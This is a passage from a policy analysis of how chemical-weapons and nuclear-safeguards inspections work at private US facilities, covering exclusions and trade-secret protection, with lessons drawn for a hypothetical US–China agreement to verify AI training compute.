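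The two teams then discuss a plan, and the 96 hours allowed for inspecting a Schedule 2 plant begin at noon. The inspectors usually start with an optional "windshield tour" of the whole site to see how the laboratory, warehouse and waste treatment fit together. After that they follow the thiodiglycol on foot, from the raw materials through the reactors to storage and waste. They may take photographs, interview staff and ask to see other buildings if something is unclear.

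BIS's *Lessons learned from industry inspections* lists things that might make inspectors suspect undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, including guard dogs, coiled razor wire, decontamination equipment, blast protection and a clinic equipped to treat exposure to chemical agents. American plants often have some of these for ordinary safety or legal reasons, and BIS suggests that managers be ready to explain them.

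The records review is more exacting. For a Schedule 2 chemical the inspectors ask for a "material balance" covering the three previous years and the current year to date. The opening stock plus everything the plant made should equal everything that left plus the closing stock. With invented figures for stocks and American sales, the Ohio plant's balance for 2026 might look like this:

| Thiodiglycol, 2026 | Kilograms |
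|---|---|
| Stock on January 1 | 1,200 |
| Produced | 12,346 |
| **To account for** | **13,546** |
| Exported to Germany | 3,000 |
| Sold to American customers | 9,100 |
| Used in the plant's own inks | 700 |
| Stock on December 31 | 730 |
| **Accounted for** | **13,530** |

Sixteen kilograms are missing, about 0.1 percent of the total. The managers have to explain the gap, and residue in drums or material lost as waste would be a normal explanation. The inspectors then choose some batch records and check the yearly figures against them. These checks are good evidence that nobody diverted a ton, but weaker evidence about small amounts, since 16 kilograms is 160 times the 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals that would trigger a declaration.

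Chemical analysis could settle some of these doubts, and inspectors have the right to request a sample at a Schedule 2 plant. The laboratory may test it only for undeclared scheduled chemicals unless the parties agree otherwise. Up to February 2006, however, OPCW teams had taken samples during industry inspections only twice worldwide, both times at the inspected country's request and neither time in the United States. The OPCW expected to sample more often at Schedule 2 plants after that.

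The inspectors must finish by noon on Sunday. Within the next 24 hours, they review their written preliminary findings with the host team and the company. The host team proposes corrections, and the two team leaders sign the findings. The plant does not receive a pass or fail grade. The OPCW sends its final report about two weeks after the inspectors return to The Hague, and the company has at least seven working days to comment. BIS then writes to the company about anything it must fix, such as an inaccurate declaration. Finally, the company must report what the visit cost, in this case by August 7.

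### Time limits and facility agreements

The Ohio plant's timetable applies only to Schedule 2 sites. Some other sites get more notice and some get less, and most have much shorter inspections.

| Site or visit | Notice to the US government | Longest visit | Facility agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 72 hours for the first visit and 24 for later ones, before inspectors land in the country | No treaty limit for the first visit; later ones as the agreement provides | Required |
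| Schedule 2 | 48 hours before they reach the site | 96 hours | Required unless the company and the OPCW agree to do without |
| Schedule 3 and unscheduled organics | 120 hours before they reach the site | 24 hours | Only if the company asks |
| Challenge inspection | 12 hours before they land | 84 hours | Not needed |

The two team leaders can agree to extend a visit, but the American leader must consult the company first. Inspections of Schedule 3 and unscheduled organic plants are limited to 24 hours, which is too short for a full material balance. Inspectors therefore spot-check production logs, maintenance records and utility reports to see whether output falls within the declared range.

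A facility agreement between the US government and the OPCW sets the procedures for future inspections of one site. The company is not a party, but it may help BIS prepare, observe the negotiations as far as the treaty permits, and comment on the text before it is signed. The inspectors and the host team draft the agreement during a visit, usually the first, when both can see the equipment under discussion. A new Schedule 1 producer must have its agreement in place before it makes more than 100 grams in total.

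The company can argue over routes, records and safety rules without the time limits of an inspection. It gives up little in return, since it can still refuse consent to any later inspection. The OPCW gets a predictable visit but loses some surprise, because managers know in advance roughly where its inspectors will go.

### Disputes over boundaries and records

The most common problem is confusion about the boundaries of the site. Inspectors have access to the declared "plant site", which the rules define by operational control (who runs the plants and makes the decisions). The boundary is often the fence line, but several independent businesses can share one fenced chemical complex. Inspectors who know only the name of the complex may expect to see all of it, so BIS advises companies to name the declared part separately and to bring official documents that support the boundary they have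 drawn.

During the first eighteen months of inspections, inspectors and their American hosts disagreed several times about how much access the treaty required. Those disputes led to the windshield tour and to BIS's detailed guidance on drawing boundaries. OPCW teams also became better at giving reasons for what they asked to see.

Records have also caused problems. Inspectors wanted paper originals when companies had only electronic files or kept the files elsewhere. Some head offices had filled in declarations with sales figures, although the rules require production figures, so the companies had to amend them. When a plant has changed owners, the previous owner may still have the records, and BIS has to get them.

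The boundary would be harder to draw at the hypothetical campus than at most chemical complexes, because the cloud company runs the buildings but the developer decides what 60,000 of the accelerators do. A definition based on "operational control" could apply to either.

### When the IAEA visits

Before visiting a private American site, the IAEA must give the US government a chance to answer its questions, unless the delay would defeat the visit's purpose. Suppose the metalworking company that exports enrichment tubes declared a shipment of 200 to Japan, but Japan reported receiving 180. Under eCFR's *Complementary access*, BIS would pass the IAEA's question to the company, which would normally have 15 calendar days to answer. A customs record showing that 20 tubes were returned as defective would probably resolve the discrepancy.

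If it does not, the agency can request complementary access. The Additional Protocol requires at least 24 hours' written notice, with the reasons and the planned activities, except that inspectors already on site can request access on two hours' notice. BIS sends an advance team only "if time and other circumstances permit", and 24 hours may often be too short to send one.

At the tube maker, the inspectors could look around, read production and shipping records, take radiation readings and swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material. Under the protocol, the IAEA must tell the government what it did within 60 days of the visit, and report any results within 30 days of reaching them. The IAEA may also visit uranium mines selectively, without first having a question to resolve, to check that no undeclared nuclear material or activity is present.

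This process puts less strain on companies than the chemical one, because most questions can be settled by letter. It also relies more on the agency to spot problems. An IAEA analyst has to notice the missing 20 tubes before the agency follows up, whereas the OPCW can inspect a randomly chosen plant even if its paperwork looks perfect.

### How many visits there have been

BIS had hosted 67 inspections of American plants by February 2006 and reported that it had been able to demonstrate compliance at every site. It marked the hundredth inspection with a ceremony in November 2008 and reported no known loss of confidential business information in any of them (BIS 2008). Inspections had averaged about one a month since the program began.

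The government should have a current total, because the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title requires the president to report to Congress on inspections every year, in both classified and unclassified form. PolicyRisk's summary of that provision, *Annual Report on Inspections*, says the report must include the number of inspections held in the United States. One visit a month since 2008 would bring the total to a little over 300 by now. The 21 a year that BIS assumed in its 2025 paperwork estimate would bring it closer to 480. Both figures ignore the pandemic, so the lower one is probably more accurate.

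The OPCW announced its 3,000th industry inspection worldwide in August 2015 (OPCW 2015). At the pace it has kept since, the total is probably now around 5,000. In 2025 it carried out 200 inspections in 39 countries, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Of these, 130 were at plants making unscheduled organics, 49 at Schedule 2 sites, 11 at Schedule 1 sites and 10 at Schedule 3 sites. The OPCW planned 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but the Director-General warned that worsening security, travel costs and restrictions in some countries might keep it from completing the 2026 plan. Late payments by members also forced the organization to draw €3 million from its reserves in 2025.

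Inspections are few for the size of the industry. When the OPCW was planning its expansion to 241 visits a year, it counted nearly 5,000 inspectable plants, about 85 percent of them in the unscheduled class. If that count still roughly holds, 130 visits a year to unscheduled plants reach each one about once every 33 years on average.

BIS's rules do not give the equivalent figure for the nuclear protocol. The IAEA publishes worldwide totals, recently well over 100 complementary access visits a year, but keeps its evaluations of individual countries confidential. The number of visits to private American companies is probably very small, because the IAEA has limited staff and little reason to search for a secret weapons program in a country that openly has nuclear weapons.

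### Would inspectors catch a cheat?

The American record shows that companies will admit foreign inspectors and that the visits do them little harm. That was in real doubt in 1997. A hundred visits without a reported leak is decent evidence that the harm is small, although a company might never learn of a leak or might prefer not to report one.

The record is much weaker evidence that the inspections would catch someone hiding a weapons program. Every plant that received a routine visit had declared itself and had at least a day's warning, and most had several days'. An American Chemical Society conference paper calls routine inspections "cooperative events", and the teams check declarations rather than investigate. When the OPCW announced its three-thousandth inspection, it said that the visits had confirmed compliance at those sites. Probably few or none of the sites were in violation,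 so the result would have looked the same even if the inspectors couldn't have found a violator.

Syria is a harder test, although it involves a government's own weapons rather than a private plant. It joined the convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile, and the OPCW verified its destruction. From 2014 the organization's experts reported gaps in the declaration. They identified 26 issues, seven of which had been settled by March 2026. Meanwhile the regime kept using chemical weapons. In January 2026 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one gas cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people.

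Proof that the omissions were deliberate came only after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. The new authorities let inspectors visit suspected sites, interview weapons experts and copy tens of thousands of pages. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) says that the old government had tried "continuously but unsuccessfully" to mislead the organization's staff. "Unsuccessfully" is fair in that the staff's experts noticed the declaration was wrong, but for eleven years they could not establish how much was hidden. More than 100 locations may have been involved.

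Even a friendly government can lose evidence. In August 2025 former regime experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW asked the Syrian authorities to leave them in place, and the two sides postponed the visit because the area was unsafe. When inspectors arrived on January 27, 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them on December 24 and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The inspectors found possible parts of them there.

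The US government would presumably help inspectors expose a company that was cheating on its own. A bigger concern in a compute agreement with China would be a developer that cheats with its government's approval, which would be more like Syria than the Ohio plant.

### The inspection that nobody has demanded

Under the convention, a member that suspects an undeclared site can demand a challenge inspection. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The suspicious government can also start by asking for clarification. Under BIS's *Part 717*, an American company covered by the rules then has five working days to supply the facts that BIS requests.

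No challenge inspection took place in the convention's first 25 years, which ended in 2022, and there is no sign of one since. The Director-General's account of the OPCW's work in March 2026 covered Syria, Ukraine, Sudan and the poisoning of Alexei Navalny but mentioned no challenge inspections. The organization still trains for them as "contingency operations", according to its *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026).

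Some defenders of the right to demand an inspection say it deters violations. A government may decide not to build a secret plant if foreign inspectors could arrive within days. Successful deterrence would explain why nobody has demanded an inspection, but the record would look the same if the right had no effect. Syria also kept its undeclared sites for eleven years while this right existed.

The other explanation is that governments are afraid to use it. An accuser may have to reveal how it got its information. The accused has days to clean up, and if the inspectors find nothing, it can claim they cleared it. The Council can decide that the accuser abused the right and should bear some of the cost. The accused may also demand an inspection in return, perhaps at a site the accuser would not want to open.

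Governments' responses to suspected breaches support this explanation. After the Skripal poisoning in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to analyze samples on British soil and did not demand to see a Russian laboratory. Ukraine has received three technical assistance visits, which confirmed tear gas in samples from the front but did not establish who had used it. In 2025 the United States accused Sudan's government of using chemical weapons and imposed sanctions. As of March 2026 the countries involved were still holding talks under the treaty's clarification article. The Director-General said he had received no "sufficiently substantiated request" for anything more and could not act on his own initiative.

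In all of these cases the accuser chose a step that did not require the accused to grant access. The threat of inspection may deter some violations, but it is hard to see why a government would fear an inspection that its rivals have been unwilling to request for almost thirty years. This reluctance would probably be greater between two members, because an American demand to inspect a Chinese data center would likely prompt a Chinese demand to inspect an American one.

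### Soviet monitors in Utah

Neither treaty has placed inspectors permanently at a private American plant. The CWC permits the OPCW to install monitoring instruments at Schedule 1 facilities, but BIS does not expect it to do so at the companies BIS regulates. The nearest precedent is older and comes from missile control.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk, which had assembled the banned SS-20, still assembled a permitted long-range missile with a very similar first stage. Analysts could not reliably tell the two missiles apart in satellite images once they were in their canisters, so the United States wanted inspectors at the factory gate. In exchange, Soviet inspectors could monitor a plant in Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made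 rocket motors for the banned Pershing II.

Each side could keep up to 30 monitors at the other's plant around the clock. The Soviet team, and later the Russian one, stayed from the summer of 1988 until the monitoring period ended in 2001. The monitors could patrol the perimeter and check vehicles leaving the plant that were large and heavy enough to carry a banned missile or its longest stage. They had no general right to enter the buildings, and Hercules kept making motors for permitted American missiles a short distance from the monitors.

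The arrangement suited missiles because a stage several meters long has to leave through a gate. It also depended on Hercules having a strong reason to agree, as a defense contractor whose main customer at the plant had just signed the treaty. A cloud company with thousands of private customers would be under much less pressure to agree.

Disputes arose even with inspectors permanently on site. In March 1990, during an argument over how the new X-ray scanner should work, Soviet officials moved missiles out of Votkinsk before the Americans could scan the canisters. The Americans at the gate saw the missiles leave and reported it at once, whereas a team that came once a year would have had to find out from the records. The two governments settled the scanner's rules soon afterward.

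## National security exclusions

Under both agreements, the US government can keep inspectors out of sites it considers too sensitive. The law that implements the CWC lets the president refuse an inspection requested by the OPCW. Under the Additional Protocol, the government can leave a sensitive activity out of its declaration, so the IAEA will usually not know to ask about it.

### A sentence in a statute and an article in a treaty

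For chemical weapons inspections, section 6727 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code lets the president deny a request to inspect "any facility in the United States" after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The only limit is that the refusal must be "consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons". The power covers routine and challenge inspections, at private plants as well as military bases. The president does not have to give a reason. The yearly report to Congress covers "inspections made", which may not include those the president refused.

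The convention itself gives governments no right to refuse a challenge inspection. A government may restrict what inspectors see in order to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but it must then make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion in another way. A president who refused an inspection outright would be acting lawfully under US law but would put the United States in breach of the convention. The United States had itself proposed inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, when Vice President George H. W. Bush went to Geneva in 1984, as the arms control analyst Amy Smithson notes in *Still Rudderless*, an assessment written in mid-1999.

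The nuclear exclusion is in Article 1.b of the Additional Protocol, which exempts any case in which applying the protocol would give the IAEA access to activities "with direct national security significance to the United States", or to related locations or information. The IAEA accepted this text, so the United States does not breach the agreement by using the exclusion. The idea goes back to 1967, when President Lyndon Johnson offered to accept the safeguards that the United States was asking of others, except on its nuclear weapons programs. According to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004), the United States has "sole discretion" over when the exclusion applies and told the IAEA that it would make "full and repeated use" of it.

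The exclusion also determines what the United States declares. The committee explains that the government reports only unclassified activities that it can open enough for the IAEA to verify. The government has also told the agency to judge the completeness of American declarations only for civil nuclear work. The declarations are therefore supposed to be accurate but need not list all the nuclear work in the country. These omissions do the IAEA little harm because the United States may lawfully have nuclear weapons, but under the CWC a hidden site might be the violation that inspectors were looking for.

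### How the Pentagon applies the nuclear exclusion

Six agencies, including the Energy Department and the CIA, can have a part in nuclear exclusions. The Pentagon published its procedure in *Application of the National Security Exclusion to the Agreements* (2019). Suppose a company that makes enrichment tubes also makes a part for a Navy program in the same workshop. Because the company must report its tube making under the protocol, its defense contract requires it to notify the program manager, the official who runs the Navy project. Under *National security exclusion*, a rule in the Pentagon's purchasing regulations (DFARS), the manager can then either carry out a security assessment of whether and how the IAEA could visit, or send the Navy's treaty office a written justification for keeping the IAEA out.

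The Pentagon's "nuclear treaty manager" obtains the company's draft declaration from the Commerce Department and circulates it to the military services and defense agencies. They have 60 calendar days to identify anything the government should leave out. The treaty manager then sends Commerce a combined list of exclusions. The president must then give Congress at least 60 days' notice before adding anything to the declaration or removing anything from it. The U.S. Code requires a reason for each change and a certification that every agency with a security interest has examined each entry. Congress would therefore learn that a declared site was about to be removed, but not necessarily that the Pentagon had kept another site off the declaration from the start.

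When officials are unsure, the rules favor secrecy. If a service lacks essential information at the end of its review, the Pentagon excludes the activity until the information arrives. If agencies still disagree about an exclusion when an IAEA visit is due, the Pentagon's representatives on the host team must apply it. If circumstances change, the Pentagon can at any time exclude an activity that the United States has already declared. However, officials must use managed access "to the maximum extent possible" and exclude a place only if managed access would not protect it.

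The Pentagon reads the exclusion in Article 1.b broadly, although the word "direct" suggests a narrow one. Its definition covers any current or former defense activity associated with military capability, including supply, infrastructure and personnel, and applies to space that the department owns, leases, funds or uses. The Pentagon can also exclude a civilian facility if its "proximity to or association with" a defense site could expose that site to the IAEA. It could exclude the Navy work at the tube maker, and if covering equipment would not hide that work, it could also exclude the civilian production line.

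The president must also order vulnerability and counterintelligence assessments at least every five years for all sites open to the IAEA. Five years would be too long for computing, since a site could replace all its chips in that time. According to an article on AI verification in War on the Rocks (2026), a country has to consider what a rival could infer from inspection data today and what the rival could infer from the stored data later with better analytical tools.

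### Who may inspect and what they may take

The United States can reject a newly appointed IAEA inspector within three months of learning of the appointment, and it can withdraw its acceptance later. The U.S. Code also bars nationals of countries the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism, such as Iran and North Korea, from entering to carry out inspections.

The right to reject inspectors can affect how they work. Under the CWC, a government can withdraw its approval of an OPCW inspector without explanation. Smithson points out that an inspector rejected by several countries would be stuck at headquarters, which gives inspectors a reason to be careful about what they write down. This problem would be worse in an agreement between only two countries. China is not on the terrorism list, but American security officials would probably suspect many Chinese inspectors of working for Chinese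 intelligence, and China would suspect the Americans. Without a limit on rejections, either government could reject every engineer who knew enough to find anything.

The restrictions on environmental sampling are even tighter. Traces in soil or dust can reveal what a plant made and sometimes how, as the mock inspection of the propellant plant showed. The government told the Senate that it would use the exclusion to stop the IAEA from sampling at any current or former nuclear weapons production site. Congress then restricted sampling at every other American location, including private ones.

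Before the IAEA can swab a surface at the tube maker, the president must determine and report to Congress that the sample will expose nothing of direct national security significance. The United States must also have requested the sampling itself or had enough opportunity to consult the IAEA. The hardest requirement to meet is that the sampling be necessary to improve the IAEA's ability to detect secret nuclear work in a country without nuclear weapons. Under the statute, setting a good example or building political support for sampling does not count, although setting an example was the main reason the United States joined the protocol. A swab from an American workshop would rarely help find a hidden plant abroad, so the rule comes close to banning such sampling.

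The nearest equivalent at a data center would be copying a server log or attaching a measuring device. If Congress allowed these steps only when they helped to detect cheating in China, China could allow them only when they helped to detect cheating in the United States, and neither side would collect anything.

### Did the chemical clause invite imitation?

The refusal power drew criticism even before it became law. In 1998 the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, reported that OPCW officials were especially worried about it. Smithson had argued in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the clause "directly contradicts" the duty to accept challenge inspections anywhere on American territory, and that other governments would use the same excuse to refuse American requests. She also considered the clause unnecessary because the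 convention already had ways to stop and punish frivolous requests. Some Clinton administration officials called it boilerplate that no president would use. Senator Pete Domenici, a New Mexico Republican, answered that in that case it "merely opens the door for other nations to follow our lead".

Some governments followed American restrictions, but Smithson gives no example of a country that had copied the power to refuse an inspection. Two governments told the OPCW's director-general that they would copy the ban on sending samples abroad. Smithson also reports that Russia and South Korea repeated American arguments almost word for word when they limited the tagging and sampling of their own chemical munitions, and that India objected to weighing equipment after the United States had done so. Much of her evidence on these disputes comes from anonymous interviews. Governments also weakened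 the inspections on their own initiative. Germany, France and Japan, for example, pushed for a rule that lets host governments photocopy inspectors' notebooks.

The dates do not support the defense that the Senate would not have consented to the treaty without the clause. The ban on sending samples abroad was one of the Senate's conditions for consent in April 1997, but the refusal power came in the implementing bill, which the Senate passed the following month. It is more plausible that the clause helped to get the bill through Congress. The Senate approved the same language again in May 1998 by 90 votes to 4, but as part of a bill on sanctions against companies that helped Iran build missiles, so the vote is weak evidence of how many senators cared about the clause. Domenici's objection shows that at least one Republican would have preferred the law without it.

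The other defense, that presidents have hardly used the power, is probably correct. No public record shows a president refusing an OPCW inspection, and other members would have had good reason to publicize a refusal. But no member has ever demanded a challenge inspection, so no president has had one to refuse. Routine inspections take place at declared plants, few of which have military secrets. The clause would do the damage Smithson predicted only if a government under suspicion cited the American law to keep inspectors out, which has not happened.

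The clause may also have made the United States less willing to demand inspections abroad. *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 2001 assessment published by the Arms Control Association, criticized the United States for failing to use challenge inspections to resolve its suspicions about other members. A government that reserves the right to refuse inspections is in a weak position to insist on them elsewhere, although fear of retaliation would explain the reluctance just as well.

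The Pentagon reviews possible nuclear exclusions every year. Its instruction does not require it to publish how many exclusions it makes.

### A defense agency in a shared building

The Senate committee considered sites that mix civilian and military work, such as an installation that does unclassified nuclear research alongside weapons work. It expected the government to give the IAEA managed access to the civilian part if the classified part could be fully protected. The hypothetical campus presents the same problem, but its civilian and military users share more equipment.

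Suppose the campus has four buildings with 25,000 accelerators each. The defense agency's 10,000 are in Building D, along with 15,000 that the cloud company rents to ordinary customers. The AI developer's 60,000 and the remaining 15,000 are in the other three buildings. The four buildings share a substation, a network and a maintenance staff. The government could exclude the whole campus, Building D, or only the agency's workload (the computing jobs it runs). The table shows how long the unchecked accelerators, running at a third of their peak speed, would need for a training run of 10^26 operations.

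| What the government excludes | What inspectors could still check | Accelerators whose use nobody checks | Time needed for a run of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The campus | Nothing on site | 100,000 | 35 days |
| Building D | The number and use of 75,000 accelerators | 25,000 | 139 days |
| The agency's workload | The number of all 100,000 accelerators and the use of 90,000 | 10,000 | 347 days |

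Excluding the campus would protect the agency best, but it would also remove a leading AI developer from the agreement because the agency uses a tenth of the machines there. Other developers could then avoid inspection by renting space at a campus with a defense tenant, and cloud companies could sell such space for that purpose.

Excluding Building D would leave the developer's current machines open to inspection. But the cloud company could rent the building's 15,000 commercial accelerators to the developer for a second training run, and inspectors would have no way to find out.

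Excluding only the workload leaves much less room for cheating, but it works only if the agency uses a fixed set of machines. Cloud customers often rent capacity by the hour, and the operator's software places their jobs wherever there is room. If the exclusion followed the agency's jobs around the campus, the company could label any job as defense work. The agreement would have to tie the exclusion to particular racks and require notice before the agency moved to others. Classified work normally runs on dedicated machines, so this should not be a great burden.

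Even a fixed set of racks would reveal the agency's approximate computing capacity through the shared power supply. If inspectors know that the whole campus draws 150 megawatts and can see from the meters that the commercial halls draw 135, they can estimate that the agency uses 15 megawatts and has about 10,000 accelerators. Hourly readings would reveal more, because a jump in the agency's share during a crisis would show that it was preparing for something. According to the article in War on the Rocks, monitoring could reveal how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power. To limit this, the agency could have its own substation, or inspectors could receive only quarterly averages, which would hide short-term jumps but still show the size of the agency's share.

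If fast links connect the agency's racks to the developer's, the developer could use the excluded accelerators in a commercial training run. Inspectors would therefore need to confirm that only ordinary, slower connections cross the boundary. They could do this without entering the agency's hall by examining the cables where they leave it.

Inspectors could interview maintenance staff who work in both areas about the commercial halls, with an American escort present, as they do with company employees at chemical plants. But the Pentagon's definition covers personnel, so it might exclude anyone who also services the agency's racks. The cloud company could avoid this by assigning separate crews, at some expense.

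If the government copied the Pentagon's nuclear rules for computing, several of them would work badly at the campus. The agency's hall would reasonably qualify as leased or used space, but the definition also covers space that the department funds. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If the campus's developer had a contract like that, the Pentagon could argue that the exclusion also covered some of its 60,000 accelerators.

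The rule on missing information would cause more trouble, because the cloud company probably could not tell a reviewer whether one of the small firms was a defense subcontractor. Under the nuclear rule, the Pentagon would exclude that firm's machines until it found out. The 60-day review would also outlast a large training run that used the whole campus.

The nuclear exclusion also covers former defense sites. This makes sense at an old weapons plant, where contamination can reveal secrets decades later. But if an agency left a data center and a bank took over its racks, an inspector would find little once the drives had been wiped or replaced. A compute rule could therefore end the exclusion once the agency had cleared its machines.

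### If China has the same exclusion

Under an agreement limiting AI development in the United States and China, each government would worry most about what the other's military was doing. If both could exclude military computing at their own discretion, either could move a forbidden training run into an excluded data hall.

The same exclusion would also work differently in the United States and China. The Pentagon publishes its instruction on the exclusion, and Congress sees changes to the American declaration before the IAEA does. China has no comparable public check, so Beijing could more easily label a company's data center as military. China's additional protocol on nuclear safeguards is much narrower than the American one and mainly requires reporting on its nuclear dealings with other countries.

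Negotiators could openly exclude military computing and monitor only commercial computing. Nuclear testing provides a precedent. According to War on the Rocks, in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete test ban, while the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that would have required inspections. Both countries then moved their testing underground and carried out most of their tests after the treaty took effect. An agreement that covered only commercial computing might similarly push the most worrying training runs into military data centers.

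A cap on excluded computing would be stricter. Each government would declare how many accelerators it had excluded, without saying what they did, and the total could not exceed an agreed number. That number would have to be set according to the limit on training runs. About 9,500 H100-class accelerators can complete a run of 10^26 operations in a year, so a cap meant to rule out a secret run of that size would have to be lower, and neither military is likely to accept so few. If the limit were 10^27 operations, the cap could be about 95,000. Negotiators would have to state the cap in operations a second, because newer chips do more work. Satellites could help to check it, since 95,000 accelerators need roughly 140 megawatts and matching cooling equipment, but they could not rule out smaller, scattered excluded sites.

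Like the CWC, the agreement could also have no exclusion and leave each government to refuse an inspection and accept the consequences. Congress would almost certainly give the president a power to refuse like the one in section 6727, and China would claim the same power. Each refusal would at least be visible, and the other side could refuse inspections in return. In 1999, according to Smithson, China was one of several countries that threatened to stop OPCW inspections on their territory until the United States submitted its overdue industry declaration.

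Intelligence agencies would probably prefer the nuclear model, which lets a government exclude a site silently, because refusing an inspection shows a rival which site to watch. That signal makes refusal better for the agreement, because silently excluding a data center gives the other side no reason for suspicion.

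## Protecting confidential business information

A company cannot use the national security exclusion to protect a trade secret, because only the government can invoke it. Companies depend instead on rules that limit what inspectors may ask for and see, and on penalties and compensation if a secret gets out. Suppose the most valuable secret at the Ohio thiodiglycol plant from the earlier example is a catalyst and the temperature at which it works best. A competitor that learned both could make the same chemical more cheaply.

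### What inspectors may not ask for

Under the U.S. Code, chemical inspections do not cover a company's finances, sales and marketing, prices, personnel, research or patents, or the records it keeps to comply with environmental and workplace safety rules. They also do not cover people and vehicles entering the site. Inspectors may look at trucks leaving the site and at shipping records, presumably because either could show where a chemical went.

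Barred and permitted data often appear on the same page. If the Ohio plant hands over an invoice for the 3,000 kilograms it exported to Germany, it can black out the price and leave the weight, date and buyer visible.

All these limits apply "unless required by the Convention". This exception could be broad, because the CWC gives inspectors access to records relevant to their mission. When a company has consented to the visit, its protection therefore depends heavily on the leader of the American host team, who settles disputes over access.

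The nuclear rules contain nearly the same list but are more explicit about who can override it. Under eCFR's *Scope and conduct of complementary access*, the host team leader may allow access to a barred record, after hearing from the company and consulting the rest of the team, if access is "both appropriate and necessary" to the purpose of the visit. The protection also doesn't cover research data that the company has already had to report on certain forms. A compute statute could copy that exception by protecting research data except for the training runs that a developer must declare, so the developer couldn't withhold records of those runs as research.

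The plant's catalyst counts as a manufacturing process, which is not on the list of barred subjects. BIS's *Confidential Business Information* puts manufacturing processes in a broader category, along with chemical structures, plant designs, operating methods and the quantities of chemicals a plant uses. Inspectors may see this information if they need it, but they and the government must then treat it as confidential.

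A company usually has to identify the information it wants kept confidential. BIS automatically treats some answers on its declaration forms as confidential, including the production figures for a Schedule 2 chemical, but none on the form for unscheduled organic chemicals. To protect anything else, the company must explain in a cover letter how disclosure would hurt it. During a visit, the host team treats information as confidential only if the plant has identified it as such.

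### Covering, removing and hiding in place

Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention is based on the treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which lets a government take whatever measures it considers necessary to protect secrets, provided that it still demonstrates compliance. The government may point out equipment, documents and areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection.

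In its handbook for inspected companies, BIS suggests that staff remove sensitive papers, log off computers and cover equipment. They can also plan a route that avoids sensitive areas, or admit only some of the inspectors to a room. Another option is to "hide in place", which means leaving a sensitive object where it is and arranging the tour so that nobody pays attention to it. This can work better than a cover, since covering one reactor out of six shows the inspectors which one matters.

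At the Ohio plant, the managers might take the temperature chart off the control room wall and cover the hopper that feeds the catalyst. The inspectors still have to satisfy themselves that the plant is not making an undeclared Schedule 1 chemical, and they may reasonably ask what is under the cover. Under the nuclear rules, if managed access prevents the inspectors from doing their job, the host team must make "every reasonable effort" to offer them another way to do it. In Ohio, the company could let one inspector look behind the cover without a camera, or let the team test the liquid leaving the reactor.

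During a nuclear visit, IAEA inspectors may not remove or transmit any document, photograph or sample without the host team's consent. However, they may communicate freely with their headquarters, and the host cannot prevent them from remembering what they see. Some confidential information is easy to memorize, such as a catalyst's temperature, which is only a three-digit number.

At the hypothetical campus, the cloud company would host the visit, but many of the secrets would belong to its tenants, such as AI developers. The company might not know that a rack label or a job name on a screen reveals something about a developer's next model. A compute rule should therefore let the developer send its own representative and identify its secrets to the host team.

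### Samples that cannot leave the country

A sample carries more information than a photograph. Traces of metal in the thiodiglycol might identify the catalyst, and a laboratory that kept the sample could test it again years later with better instruments. The ban on sending American samples to foreign laboratories guards against this. The chemical statute also lets the company decide whether its own staff or the inspectors take the sample.

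The US ban on sending samples abroad conflicts with the way the CWC is supposed to settle disputed results. When inspectors send samples away for analysis, at least two OPCW-approved laboratories test them, so that the result does not depend on one laboratory's competence or honesty. The United States has had approved laboratories of its own, but a country that accused an American company of making nerve agent would have to trust laboratories that work for the government hosting the inspection. After the Skripal poisoning, laboratories outside Britain tested the samples that the OPCW collected, which made it harder for Russia to dismiss the results as British.

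The objection is weak for routine inspections, because inspectors can test samples at the plant with their own equipment, and in the early years they almost never took any at industrial sites. It is much stronger for a challenge inspection, where the result could decide whether a country has broken the treaty. If other countries copied the rule, it would also help a government hiding weapons more than it would help an honest chemical company.

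As a partial remedy, which the statute does not forbid, OPCW staff or scientists from a foreign laboratory could carry out or watch the analysis inside an American laboratory. The sample would stay in the country, and the accusing government would not have to rely on American chemists alone.

### Who else may see the file

Employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration are banned from chemical inspections. The U.S. Code also excludes both agencies from International Atomic Energy Agency visits to private sites, along with the Mine Safety and Health Administration, which would otherwise have an interest in the uranium mines.

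These bans keep regulators away from the site but do not stop them from obtaining the records. The chemical statute requires the government to give confidential information to other federal agencies for enforcing the act "or any other law". If an inspection report described an illegal waste pipe, the Environmental Protection Agency could obtain the report.

A similar ban would protect the campus even less, because BIS, which enforces the chip export controls, would probably escort the inspectors. A cloud company with a doubtful foreign customer would fear its escort more than any agency the law kept out. Congress could have a separate office escort the inspectors and restrict what information that office may share, but prosecutors would object if that protected a company that was breaking the law.

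Both statutes exempt companies' information from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request government records. The nuclear statute does this in one sentence. The chemical statute has more detailed rules, with a significant exception that requires the government to release information when it decides that release is in the national interest. The government must normally give the company 30 days' notice, and a hearing if the company objects, but it can skip the notice for reasons of national security or law enforcement.

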